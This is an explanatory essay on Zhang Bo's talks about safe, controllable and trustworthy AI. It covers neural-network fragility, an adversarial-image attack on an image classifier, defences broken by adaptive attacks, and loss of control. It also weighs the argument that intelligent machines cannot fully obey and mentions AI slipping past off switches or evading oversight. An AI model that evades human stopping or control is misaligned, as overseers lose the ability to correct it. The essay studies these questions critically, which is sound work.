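# Zhang Bo's speeches on safe, controllable and trustworthy AI

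## Who is Zhang Bo, and where has he spoken about AI safety?

Zhang Bo (张钹) is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research in China. Since at least 2019, he has publicly argued that AI is already risky and that China should develop and govern it at the same time.

Zhang graduated from Tsinghua in 1958 and stayed on to teach, according to the university's official biography, *张钹院士简介*. In 1978 he helped set up Tsinghua's research group on AI and intelligent control. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay on three senior researchers, treats this as one of the beginnings of the field in China. He worked on AI as a visiting scholar at the University of Illinois from 1980 to 1982, and the Academy elected him in 1995.

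His research covered both of the traditions that he later proposed to combine. He worked on quotient space theory, in which a program first solves a coarse version of a problem and then uses the answer to narrow its search through the detailed version, much as a traveller picks cities before streets. He also analysed neural networks and looked for better ways to build them. He went on to lead Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and by July 2023 he was its honorary dean (名誉院长), according to *浪潮翻涌，握住未来发展“金钥匙”* (2023), a report in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily (文汇报). He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products.

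Zhang argues that AI is dangerous today because the technology is immature and because people misuse it, some on purpose and some by mistake. He proposes to fix the immaturity with a new kind of AI, which he calls third-generation AI, that would combine human knowledge with learning from data. To reduce misuse, he would govern people, meaning the researchers and the users, more than machines. He thinks this work should proceed together, and told Cheng (2021), in *AI needs to be safe and controllable, experts say*, that "innovative development and safety governance are equally important". However, he adds that a machine needs some freedom to be intelligent, so human control over it cannot be complete.

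### The technology he is talking about

Symbolic AI is the older approach, which Zhang calls the "first generation". People write facts and rules into the machine, and the machine draws conclusions from them. 纪 (2026) gives an example in *人工智能前沿进展与大模型时代的人才培养*, a set of lecture slides from Xiamen University. A system holding a few facts about malaria can answer that the drug artemisinin inhibits the malaria parasite, and that malaria is a disease. It cannot answer what the malaria parasite is, because nobody wrote that fact down. Such systems could solve well-defined problems but could not learn, according to *Chinese university aims to bring trust, resilience to next-generation AI* (2019), a Xinhua report on one of Zhang's talks.

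A neural network learns from examples instead. It consists of many simple units joined by connections, and training gradually adjusts the strength of those connections until the network's outputs match the examples. This is Zhang's "second generation". The slides by 纪 give a similar example of a network trained on labelled translations, which can give the English and the French for "computer" but cannot add one and two. The network's knowledge is stored in a large set of numbers that no person wrote, which is why people struggle to explain its answers or predict when it will fail.

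Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text. In a 2023 talk in Shanghai, reported by 文汇报, Zhang explained them through three inventions. Word embeddings turn each word into a list of numbers, so that words with related meanings get similar lists. The transformer, a network design based on a mechanism called attention, lets the model weigh which other words in a passage matter to the one it is processing. The training task is to predict the next word, so the text supplies the correct answers and nobody has to label it. These models use second-generation methods, but Zhang set ChatGPT apart from both earlier generations because it could move between fields, whereas they could do only one task in one restricted field. He credited it with "sparks" of artificial general intelligence, though only in language.

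### The talks and what survives of them

Dated public records exist for six occasions between 2019 and 2026, but they vary considerably in quality. For CCAI 2019, a Chinese AI conference, the record is an entry in 雷峰网's *张钹*, where the technology site Leiphone collects its coverage of him. The entry gives a headline, roughly "the charm of AI is that it is always on the road", and a one-line summary about systematic analysis and forward planning, but does not establish that he discussed safety that day. A press report by Cui (2022), in *Experts*, covers his 2022 talk at Wuzhen, the town that hosts China's World Internet Conference. The fullest text is from his most recent speech, the closing address to an industry summit, in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

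| Date | Venue | Audience | Subject | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2019 | Opening of the Center for Fundamental Theories at Tsinghua's AI institute | University event with press coverage | Weaknesses of current AI; plan for third-generation research | English press report, mostly paraphrase (Xinhua) |
| 21 September 2019 (date of report) | CCAI 2019 | Chinese AI conference | AI as unfinished work | Headline and one-line summary (雷峰网) |
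| 25 June 2021 (date of report) | Remarks to China Daily | Readers of an English-language newspaper | Fragile algorithms; equal weight for development and safety | English press report with quotations (Cheng) |
| 10 November 2022 | World Internet Conference, Wuzhen, forum on AI and digital ethics | Chinese and foreign attendees | Losing control of AI; attacks; deepfakes | English press report (Cui); some passages translated by Logogram |
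| 7 July 2023 (date of report) | World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), Shanghai | Conference audience from research and industry | ChatGPT's strengths and failures; third-generation AI | Chinese press report (文汇报) |
| 10 January 2026 | AGI-Next, Beijing, hosted by Tsinghua and the AI company Zhipu | Founders and researchers from leading Chinese AI companies | AI as a new "subject"; alignment; duties of entrepreneurs | Abridged English translation of a Chinese transcript (ChinaTalk) |

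The list is surely incomplete. Chinese-language searches turn up no text of a talk by Zhang at the BAAI Conference (智源大会), the annual meeting of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and news searches turn up no talk of any kind after January 2026. He may still have spoken at the conference or given later talks that are hard to find.

Even the AGI-Next text has passed through several intermediaries. A technology blogger known as Cyber Zen Heart published the Chinese transcript, which ran to about forty pages for the whole event, and ChinaTalk cut the discussion to half that length in English. The press reports are less exact still, and translations of the Wuzhen talk differ on an important point. In Cui's version, Zhang said "it appears as though we've started to lose control sooner than expected". In Logogram's, he said "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence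 remains so rudimentary". Cui's wording suggests that the loss of control may have begun, while Logogram's states that it has already happened.

Another discrepancy may be worse. Cui reported that Zhang asked people to give "the AI industry" liberty and autonomy to develop. Logogram translates an undated remark in which Zhang says machines need "a certain degree of freedom and initiative" to become intelligent. The two sentences are so similar that they may come from the same Chinese original. If so, the newspaper turned a technical claim about machines into a plea on behalf of companies. Nobody can settle this without the Chinese text, and any argument that rests on a single English phrase of Zhang's deserves some suspicion.

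### Four Chinese words

Zhang's vocabulary raises a similar problem. At WAIC in 2023, he said that China's third-generation AI should be 安全、可信、可控、可靠 (safe, trustworthy, controllable and reliable), but other Chinese writing on AI often uses the same four words in varying combinations.

可控 (*kěkòng*) means controllable and 可靠 (*kěkào*) means reliable. 可信 (*kěxìn*) literally means "can be trusted" and is usually translated as "trustworthy". China Daily has been inconsistent. In its 2021 report, Zhang calls for AI that is "safe, reliable and credible", while in its 2022 report he complains that algorithms "aren't safe, trustworthy or reliable". "Credible" is probably also a translation of 可信, and a poor one, because in English a credible system sounds like one that people happen to believe.

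安全 (*ānquán*) is the hard term to translate because it covers both safety and security. English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against enemies, so a translator has to choose. In 2021, Cheng translated Zhang's words as "safety governance" and, three sentences later, "security hazards", though the hazard was an algorithm meeting conditions unlike its training, with no enemy involved. An English reader could easily think Zhang had changed the subject.

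Official writing uses 安全 even more broadly. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (魏, 周 et al., 2026), a commentary by Xinhua reporters on Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech at WAIC, uses it within a page or two for data security, the cybersecurity law, national security and the safety of AI systems. The commentary also quotes Xi as saying that AI should be a 可信 tool for humanity, and defines 可信 as 安全, 可靠 and 可控. Zhang used the same four words at WAIC three years earlier, but he listed 可信 alongside the other three rather than defining it by them.

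Zhang nearly always uses "controllable" to mean that a person can direct and stop the machine. In the 2021 article, RealAI's chief executive, Tian Tian, seems to use the word partly to refer to who owns the technology. Tian asked for applications to be "controllable, especially in core technologies", shortly after a passage on China's need for self-reliance in science.

Another pair of Chinese terms matters for Zhang's view of where harm comes from. 滥用 (*lànyòng*) is deliberate misuse, such as fraud with a faked video. 误用 (*wùyòng*) is mistaken use that causes unintended harm, and Logogram translates it as "accidents". The English word "misuse" can cover both. According to the 2021 report, Zhang said that when a self-driving system meets an emergency it cannot handle, "the technology will be misused". This makes little sense in English, but it would make sense if the word he used was 误用.

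### Does he mean it?

A reader outside China may wonder whether any of this shows what Zhang thinks. Thomas Mahnken of CSBA, an American think tank, told a congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China about AI's risks. Logogram responds to him with a careful argument.

The essay concedes that prominent people in China generally avoid contradicting Communist Party guidelines, and that some repeat messages officials have given them. But it argues that experts have considerable room to speak about their own subject where the leadership has not yet settled on a view, and that what they choose to say then is some evidence of what they believe. It also accepts that some scientists may talk about AI safety out of vanity, to join a supposed global class of far-sighted technologists, and that this is more likely the more recent and superficial their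 interest is. It rejects the idea that the statements are a show for foreigners. Most are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and nobody promotes them abroad, so whatever the intention, their main effect has been on opinion within China.

The essay's other two subjects hold different opinions on AI safety, which a central script is unlikely to have produced. Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University and chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was writing in 2015 about machines that surpass the human brain. He signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on training the largest models, and later said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield. In June 2026 he told reporters that AI which improves itself is "feasible but not controllable" (智东西, *70分钟深度对话黄铁军*, 2026), though he was against overdramatising the danger. Zhou Bowen, who directs the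 Shanghai AI Laboratory, came to the subject later and argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. Logogram also compares what the two men say with the resources behind it, and finds that Zhou's laboratory does some of the best safety research in China, while Huang's academy has produced little despite his statements.

The argument about foreign audiences is weaker for Zhang than for the group, since three of the six records above are English-language reports by state media, and foreigners attended the Wuzhen forum. But he raised the same themes in Shanghai in 2023, and a local paper reported them in Chinese. He was also describing the fragility of neural networks in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT made the subject fashionable. However, RealAI makes money when customers worry about AI security, which Logogram rightly counts as an incentive to stress the problem.

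Zhang's agreement with official language is weak evidence of what he believes. A scientist who calls for AI that is 安全可控 ("safe and controllable") may be convinced of it or may be using the approved phrase, and scientists can also influence officials. His remarks that fit the official line poorly are better evidence of his views. 魏 and colleagues quote Xi as insisting that AI remain under human control at all times, but Zhang has said that an intelligent machine cannot obey completely. At AGI-Next, he asked whether machines ought to align with humans at all, since humans are greedy and deceptive and machines originally were not.

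## Why does he call today's AI immature, and what would third-generation AI change?

Zhang's technical complaint is that neural networks recognise patterns without understanding what the patterns stand for. In *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence", 2020), Zhang and his Tsinghua colleagues Zhu Jun and Su Hang argued that symbolic AI imitates human reasoning, neural networks imitate human perception, and neither will reach real intelligence alone. They said AI has to combine the two. An English version, *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence*, came out in 2023.

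### What symbolic AI could do

Symbolic AI is based on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's idea that thinking consists of manipulating symbols according to rules. Early researchers looked for general methods of reasoning, such as trial and error, but their programs could do little more than stack blocks and play noughts and crosses. Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford then had more success by giving programs expert knowledge of a single field. His program DENDRAL worked out the structure of organic compounds, and the later MYCIN diagnosed blood infections and prescribed antibiotics.

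The paper's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its designers drew its knowledge from 700,000 games between masters, and masters helped them tune the 6,000 parameters it used to evaluate positions. Its search algorithm skipped lines of play that could not change its move, and its hardware examined 200 million positions a second.

A person can follow the reasoning of such a system because its symbols combine into larger symbols much as parts combine into wholes. Background knowledge also lets the system learn from few examples and apply what it learns in a new field. But chess is an easy case because both players see the whole board, the rules are fixed and nothing happens by chance, whereas people usually decide with partial information in messy surroundings. People also have to supply the system's knowledge, mostly by hand, and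 Zhang, Zhu and Su compare writing down enough common sense to a Manhattan Project.

### Why neural networks break

A neural network avoids that labour. Training searches the functions the network could compute for the one with the smallest average error on the examples: f* = arg min E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where x is an input, y is the right answer and ℓ measures how wrong the network's answer is. In theory, this search finds the true function if the choice of network and error measure does not depend on the data, the number of examples grows without limit, and the examples are complete and free of noise.

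With enough good data, the method works very well. On ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures, machines misclassified about 50% of images in 2011 and 3.57% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for humans. But real data are always incomplete and noisy, so the guarantee never fully applies. A network that is too simple misses the pattern, and one that is too complex also learns the noise.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model misreads it. In one case, researchers took a photograph of the Alps that the image network Inception v3 classified correctly with 94.39% confidence. Their attack calculated which small change to each pixel would increase the network's error. It applied these changes to the whole picture and repeated the step ten times, keeping some of the direction of earlier changes. The photograph looked the same to a person, but the network now classified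 it as a dog with 99.99% confidence.

A second experiment, on another network called VGG-16, suggests why. The researchers found a neuron that responded most strongly to a small patch of a bird's head, and the network relied on that patch to recognise birds. When they showed it altered pictures of people, beer bottles and horses that contained similar patches, the neuron fired and the network classified the pictures as birds. It had learned to detect a fragment that usually comes with birds, which falls far short of learning what a bird is. Zhang sees fragility and opacity as the same problem, because a system that computes with meaningless fragments is both easy to fool and hard to explain.

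### Three designs for joining them

The paper proposes building AI from knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power together, because symbolic AI lacked data and neural networks lacked knowledge. It describes two methods of combining these approaches, and then a design that merges the two methods.

The *dual-space model* links two spaces. One holds vectors, the lists of numbers in which a neural network represents pictures and sounds. The other holds symbols with meanings, which the machine can reason with. When shown a dog, today's network finds recurring fragments of fur and edge. In the dual-space model, it would learn meaningful parts, such as legs, head and tail, and combine them to reach the symbol "dog". Knowledge about dogs would in turn guide what the network looks for. The network should then not mistake a beer bottle with a beak-like patch for a bird, because the bottle has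 no wings.

The paper's example of the reasoning half is IBM's Watson, which won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson turned the equivalent of 200 million pages of text into a structured store, found about a hundred candidate answers to a question, scored the evidence for each and ranked them by confidence. The perceptual half is much less developed. Zhang's colleagues trained a six-layer network on plain-background pictures of people, cars, elephants and birds, while forcing it to use few neurons at a time. Some of its output neurons learned to respond to the outline of a whole object. The design needs a network that learns the parts of objects, and the paper acknowledges that this one did not. It adds that a machine could not learn ideas such as eating or sleeping from pictures alone and would have to act in the world, using reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

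The *single-space model* does everything in vectors because computers handle them quickly, so words must become vectors too. The paper uses a word-embedding method called Word2Vec, which learns from which words appear near each other. Word2Vec sets the probability of finding word c near word w at p(c | w) = exp(v_c · v_w) / Σ exp(v_c′ · v_w), where each v is a word's vector and the sum runs over all possible neighbours. Training adjusts the vectors to make the neighbours found in real text more probable.

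The team tried this on a school textbook question: how many types of layer lie below the continental crust? The machine had a diagram, a passage on plate tectonics and three possible answers. It converted the words to vectors and ran the diagram through an image network. It then picked out keywords such as "crust" and "layers", used them to find the relevant regions of the diagram, and merged the vectors from the text and picture. It chose "2", the answer whose vector was closest to the result. The team reports that such systems did only slightly better than random guessing on multiple-choice questions in general.

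The *triple-space model* puts a middle space between pictures and symbols. The vectors in this space carry some meaning, as word vectors do. The paper gives no worked example, but the earlier dog example can illustrate the model. The machine would turn features of the photograph into vectors in the middle space, near those for "dog" and "tail", and then abstract the symbol from them. In the other direction, it would turn the symbol "dog" into a vector in the middle space and then into a prediction about what the picture should contain.

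The authors recommend pursuing both routes because each is uncertain. They do not know whether a machine's concepts would match human ones, because the workings of the brain are poorly understood, and they do not know how far better algorithms can repair deep learning. They report no experiment on the combined model. Zhang kept to the theme the following year in a talk that 雷峰网 lists as "实现下一代人工智能的两个范式" ("Two paradigms for realising the next generation of AI"). The two paradigms could be symbols and networks, or the dual-space and single-space routes.

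### A strange road and a school song

In June 2021, in the newspaper remarks that gave development and safety equal weight, Zhang told Cheng that existing algorithms are "very fragile" and become hazardous when the real scene is very different from the one in training. He used the self-driving car as an example of the problem of incomplete data. Engineers cannot simulate every situation on the road, so a car will sooner or later meet an emergency that its training did not cover. Unlike the failure with the Alps photograph, this one can happen without an attacker, which makes it more worrying for anyone who is not a target.

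At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2023, Zhang described testing an early version of ChatGPT about a year before, according to 文汇报. He had asked it for the words of Tsinghua's school song, and it confidently made them up. He typed in the correct words, but it kept inventing them when he asked several more times. He identified three faults: false output is inevitable, a change in the prompt can change the answer completely, and the model does not detect its own errors and is hard to correct.

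The song is weaker evidence for the last fault than it seems. A correction typed into a chat does not normally change the model's stored parameters, so ChatGPT would not have had Zhang's correction if he asked again in a new chat. If he asked in the same chat, it failed to use a correct answer already in the conversation, which is a more serious failure. The newspaper report does not make clear which he did.

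Zhang still saw a "spark" of general intelligence in ChatGPT, partly because it behaved like a person in conversation. He also thought that language models had begun to treat text as knowledge, whereas earlier systems had treated it as data. But even the models' developers could not explain where these abilities came from, and he said that the "golden key" to further progress was to work out how the models work internally.

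### Does the diagnosis still hold?

The newest figures on hallucination partly support him. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions and measures how often they guess when they cannot give the right answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put this rate at 59% in November for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, although only one model answered more questions correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

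These are not error rates over all questions, and a model that always declined to answer would score zero. Even so, the spread is hard to reconcile with the view that a neural network cannot detect when it lacks an answer. Argon, a large neural model like the others, usually declines to answer in that situation. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also reported a significant fall in hallucinations for that model, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. Zhang was right that hallucination would persist, but its extent seems to depend heavily on how developers train a model to handle uncertainty.

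Robustness is harder to judge, partly because the word covers two things. His pessimism about deliberate attacks has held up, and the failure of one of his own group's defences supports it. That defence, ADP, trains several networks together so that they agree on the right answer and disagree about the wrong ones, which should make it hard to fool them all at once. The 2020 paper presents ADP as effective, but concedes that attackers soon break most defences. Earlier that year, Florian Tramèr and colleagues had released *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, in which they broke thirteen published defences, including ADP. The 2023 English version cites their study.

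Current models handle unfamiliar surroundings much better than Zhang's 2021 remarks would suggest. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. However, unlike a road, a game has a clean screen and a definite goal. The critic Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that the later GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. This failure is closer to Zhang's worry about understanding than errors on doctored photographs are. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) still lists fragility, low robustness and poor interpretability among the bottlenecks of language models and recommends the same four ingredients as Zhang, but it relies on earlier literature and adds no new test.

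The claim that networks are opaque has weakened most. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that most individual neurons make sense, contrary to the usual view that each mixes unrelated concepts. He estimates that about nine in ten neurons in one open language model do one main thing, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Researchers at Anthropic also found, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (2026), that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

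Knowing what each neuron does is not enough to understand how millions of them produce an answer. Nor does explainability guarantee robustness. The bird neuron in the 2020 paper clearly detected a patch of a bird's head, yet the network was still easy to fool. The hope expressed in the paper that one design change would deliver both therefore looks too optimistic.

### Has anyone needed the remedy?

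The record since 2020 can be read as a refutation of the paper's argument. Developers have built nothing like the triple-space model, yet their systems have improved enormously. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and reports that it scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. This looks like a success for what the paper calls the single-space route. Zhang and his co-authors had allowed that this route might go far, but they called combining it with the other route unavoidable, which suggests they did not expect it to go this far alone.

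On the other reading, mathematicians came to trust the AI proofs of 2026 because first-generation AI made up for a weakness of the second, much as Zhang proposed. A neural network supplied the ideas, and a symbolic system guaranteed that they were right. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, and the main result has a proof in Lean, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Lean is a formal language in which a program checks every step against the rules of logic. OpenAI's November result on the fastest way to compute a Fourier transform also has a Lean proof, according to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026).

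The resemblance is limited because Lean sits outside the network and does not give the network's own concepts a meaning, which was the purpose of the dual-space model. Lean can show that a proof is correct, but not how the model found it. It also needs a statement precise enough to check, and nobody can write one for an emergency on the road. The proofs are therefore far stronger evidence for Zhang's general idea, that learned systems need explicit knowledge to be reliable, than for his design. Sheth (2021), working in South Carolina, took a similar view in *The Duality of Data and Knowledge Across the Three Waves of AI*, arguing that combining knowledge with statistical learning makes AI easier to audit.

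Zhang has since credited large models with part of what he wanted from third-generation AI. 张立庆 (2026) reports in *院士学长张钹返校，以AI哲思赋能附中育人新程* that in September 2026, in a talk later than the six listed above, Zhang told pupils at his old school in Fujian that large models combine knowledge and data. He still said that the third generation must combine the two to reach real understanding, and that language models "can talk but cannot act". This makes the theory harder to test, because in 2020 joining knowledge to data was what would set third-generation AI apart. If ordinary language models already do it, the proposal mostly says that AI should be robust, explainable and able to act. Few researchers would disagree with those aims, which don't specify what to build.

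### The company that sells the cure

RealAI, where Zhang is chief scientist, also applies his theory commercially. According to Notrice (2024), in *AI Technology Provider RealAI Completes New Round of Strategic Financing*, the company started in July 2018 with the support of the Tsinghua AI institute, which Zhang already led. Investors in that financing round included a Beijing government-backed fund for the AI industry, and part of the money was for "secure and controllable large models".

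The company's main platform, the New Generation of Safe, Reliable, and Controllable Artificial Intelligence Platform, takes its name from his vocabulary. The World Internet Conference, which presents it as an achievement, says it is based on Zhang's third-generation theory. The platform tests AI systems and defends them against attack, detects deepfakes, and lets customers compute on private data without exposing it. Its users include government, finance and critical infrastructure. The link to the theory looks loose. Defence against attack is a large part of the 2020 paper, but deepfake detection and private computation are not part of its three models, and all of these products protect existing AI rather than replace it.

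Readers of Zhang's warnings do not always learn of this commercial interest. Cheng's 2021 article quotes him and RealAI's chief executive as two experts who agree, and mentions only that Tsinghua backs the company. But Zhang did not get the idea from the business. He published an article on AI "in the post-deep learning era" in 2017, the year before RealAI existed, and the Alps photograph would fool Inception v3 regardless of who profited. The commercial interest matters more to what he emphasizes, because a company that sells protection gains little from news that ordinary training has made models safer.

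## Can a machine be both intelligent and under control, in his view?

Zhang thinks people can only partly control an intelligent machine, and that they have less control over today's machines than they think. At Wuzhen in November 2022, he said people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines' intelligence approached or passed their own. In Logogram's translation, he added that people had already lost control, while machine intelligence was still rudimentary.

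### What had people lost?

Zhang mostly described a loss of control that comes from unpredictability. Nobody can fully explain a neural network's answers, so its designers do not know in advance what it will do. Cui's China Daily report gives his examples. A system might produce biased or false information, and a decision based on it might lead to disaster. An attacker might also tamper with a system, which might then act destructively. Neither example requires a machine that pursues its own goals and resists the people who made it, which is what "losing control" of AI often suggests.

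In the same report, he also warns of a more dramatic loss of control, saying that science fiction may come true unless people guard against losing control of machines, including "potentially sentient robots". But his point about rudimentary machines only makes sense for the ordinary kind of loss of control.

Chinese usage makes it easy to confuse a lack of control with a loss of it. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of "loss of control" and generally treats it as the opposite of control. Anyone who sets a high standard for control will therefore conclude that people have lost it. Zhang's claim is true by his own high standard, which requires output to be predictable and explicable, but "lost" is an odd word because nobody ever had that sort of control over a large neural network.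 Researchers gave it up when they stopped writing rules and let machines learn from examples.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar point in September 2026 about far more capable systems. In an essay summarised in 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), he compared modern AI to something that people grow rather than design, and admitted that no laboratory had solved how to monitor and align such systems. The two kinds of lost control are connected, because engineers who cannot tell why a model gave an answer will also struggle to tell whether it is pursuing a goal they never gave it. Being unable to explain a model's answers is not, however, evidence that it is pursuing such a goal.

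### How much freedom does intelligence need?

Zhang asks for controllable AI, yet he also says that if machines are to become intelligent, "we cannot make them completely obey human 'control'" and must give them some freedom and initiative. The remark, which Logogram translates without a date, does not spell out why. His example of the self-driving car in an emergency that nobody simulated suggests the following argument:

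1. Complete control means that a machine does only what people have specified in advance.
2. An intelligent machine can deal with situations that nobody foresaw.
3. Nobody can specify in advance the response to a situation that nobody foresaw.
4. So an intelligent machine must sometimes choose a response that nobody specified.
5. So no machine can be both intelligent and completely under control.

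The second and third premises are hard to deny. The first is weaker, because it requires more than people usually mean by control. A passenger controls a taxi by naming the destination and being able to stop the ride, but leaves the steering to the driver. The chess program Deep Blue is a clearer example of initiative within a firm limit. It chose moves that its designers had not specified, but never an illegal one, because it only considered legal moves.

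Zhang's two demands are therefore consistent if "controllable" means that people set the goal, impose some limits and can stop the machine. Others in China have proposed this arrangement more explicitly. The scholar Yang Qingfeng told Xinmin Weekly (2025) that humanoid robots should have rigid value alignment in their basic ethical settings. He said their makers should not restrict their ability to evolve and should leave some room for unsupervised learning, in which nobody labels the right answers.

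Limiting a machine's freedom removes the contradiction between intelligence and control, but the chess example also shows why such a machine is hard to build. The rules of chess are few and exact, so a programmer can write them down, but nobody can do the same for "do not endanger anyone". If a neural network has to learn that limit from examples, it may mistake a dangerous act for a safe one, just as it can mistake a beer bottle for a bird. Engineers can instead put the limit outside the network, with an off switch or an isolated computer. Such a barrier does not depend on what the network understands, but the system may be clever enough to get around it.

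The conflict is worse for machines that surpass us. Zhang has said that people will lose control of such machines and should restrict and regulate them. But if intelligence needs freedom, the most intelligent machines presumably need the most freedom, and these are the ones he wants to restrict. He could say that nobody should build them, or that people should accept machines less capable than they could be, but Logogram doesn't quote him saying either.

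Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, disagree with Zhang's call for restriction. They think that advanced AI might become a subject with moral status, and that strategies based on control and containment therefore fall short. Building on Alan Turing's comparison of a learning machine to a child, they propose a kind of parenting in which people gradually reduce their control as the AI develops. This follows more naturally from Zhang's view of intelligence than restriction does. It is also riskier, because people can't foresee what an AI will become as well as parents can with a child, and they may be unable to take back control once they hand it to a more capable machine.

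### Should machines align with humans?

Zhang doubts that alignment should be the aim, even though a machine that wanted what people want might need less restraint. Logogram reports that he speculated that fully aligning a language model with humans would require giving it "self-awareness" (自我意识). He thinks this is unnecessary because machine intelligence need not be the same as human intelligence. It is unclear whether he spoke at the June 2023 BAAI Conference, which included a forum on AI safety and alignment.

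His reasoning only works if alignment means becoming like a human. He relied on the same meaning at AGI-Next when he complained that humans are greedy and deceptive and so cannot be the highest standard.

But alignment can also mean following people's intentions, or values they choose on reflection, without copying how they behave. For example, a greedy person may still want an honest accountant. Ma Xingjun, a researcher at Fudan University, told 张静 (2026), in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？*, that the ultimate goal of alignment is to connect AI with human values, social norms and law. Connecting AI with law doesn't require it to copy how people behave, since people write laws partly because they expect each other to behave worse than they should.

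*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes an approach that requires no human model of good conduct. Because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, the paper recommends machines that remain uncertain about the true objective. To see how this could help, suppose a machine estimates that an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine asks first, and the user forbids the action in the bad case, the average rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

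More generally, if U is the action's value to the user, asking is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than either E[U] or 0. A machine that pursues the user's objective therefore has a reason to let the user stop it. That reason disappears if the machine is certain the action is good, and weakens if asking is burdensome or the user judges badly. Human failings still matter in this approach because they can lead to mistakes in supervision, but the machine no longer imitates them.

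Zhang's claim that machines originally had none of our vices also fails for language models, though it is true of a chess program or an untrained network. A language model learns from text that greedy and deceptive people wrote, so it can pick up their habits before anyone tries to align it. Zeng Yi, a specialist in AI ethics and governance at Renmin University, said in July 2026 that AI is in effect a mirror of human society. *人工智能安全风险凸显* (招, 刘 and 孔, 2026) reports that his team had listed 176 patterns of negative human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in large models so far. Zeng infers that many risks have yet to surface, though some of the patterns may never carry over. Either way, much of alignment consists of removing traits that the model has already learned from people.

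Zhang makes a stronger argument when he turns to the differences between people. He told the AGI-Next audience that people were difficult to manage even as the only subject, because each has different demands. A machine that follows human intentions still needs a way to choose between them when they conflict. 孙凯奇 and 王珏, in *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构*, take the doubt about human standards much further. They fear that people could begin to take their values from machines, in a process that starts with deception, continues with people ceding authority and ends in "reverse colonisation". They propose a balance between two subjects, humans and AI. Zhang questioned the human standard at AGI-Next but did not propose giving machines an equal place.

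### Three kinds of subject

Zhang seems to use "subject" to mean something that acts in its own right, whereas a tool only serves its user. He thinks it is contradictory for people to want AI to take on more complex tasks and also fear that it will become a new subject. At AGI-Next, he divided such subjects into three levels, which ChinaTalk translates as follows.

| Level | What defines it | Has AI reached it? | Zhang's comment |
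|---|---|---|---|
| Functional or action-oriented | It acts | Yes | Welcome, because it helps people |
| Normative or responsible | It bears responsibility | No | Desirable, but technically very difficult |
| Experiential and conscious | It has consciousness | No, by implication | What people fear most |

He told company leaders that they may not need to think as far ahead as consciousness and can concentrate on the first two levels. This is sensible advice, because their products already act and none can yet take responsibility for what it does. The roboticist Chen Xiaoping, also quoted by 招, 刘 and 孔, says that responsibility becomes blurred when an opaque model gains the ability to act. However, Zhang presents machine responsibility mainly as a technical challenge, when it is also a legal and moral one. A machine has no money to pay damages, and a company could blame the machine to avoid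 paying them.

Whether companies can safely put off the third level depends on what Zhang means by "conscious". He has elsewhere warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness" (主观意识). Logogram suspects that he means long-term goals combined with awareness of its own situation and strategic planning, and finds a similar usage in a 2021 paper by Huang Tiejun and six colleagues, which in places associates consciousness with an AI's ability to evade human control. If this is what Zhang means, companies should think about the third level now, because they are already building systems that plan.

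If Zhang means inner experience, they have a better excuse to wait, but then consciousness is probably not the main thing to fear. Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* calls the Hollywood story of evil machine consciousness silly and argues that the real problem is that AI may become extremely good at achieving something other than what people want. A machine at Zhang's first level could do that without experiencing anything.

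Companies are also considering machine self-awareness. Earlier at AGI-Next, Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu, said he was "somewhat supportive" of exploring it. He described a model that could explain why it generated something, what it is and what its goals are, and he thought AI might one day be conscious too. A model that could explain its outputs would be close to the explainability Zhang has wanted for years, but its explanations would need checking because language models can produce false statements that sound confident.

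### Zeng Yi and the risk of extinction

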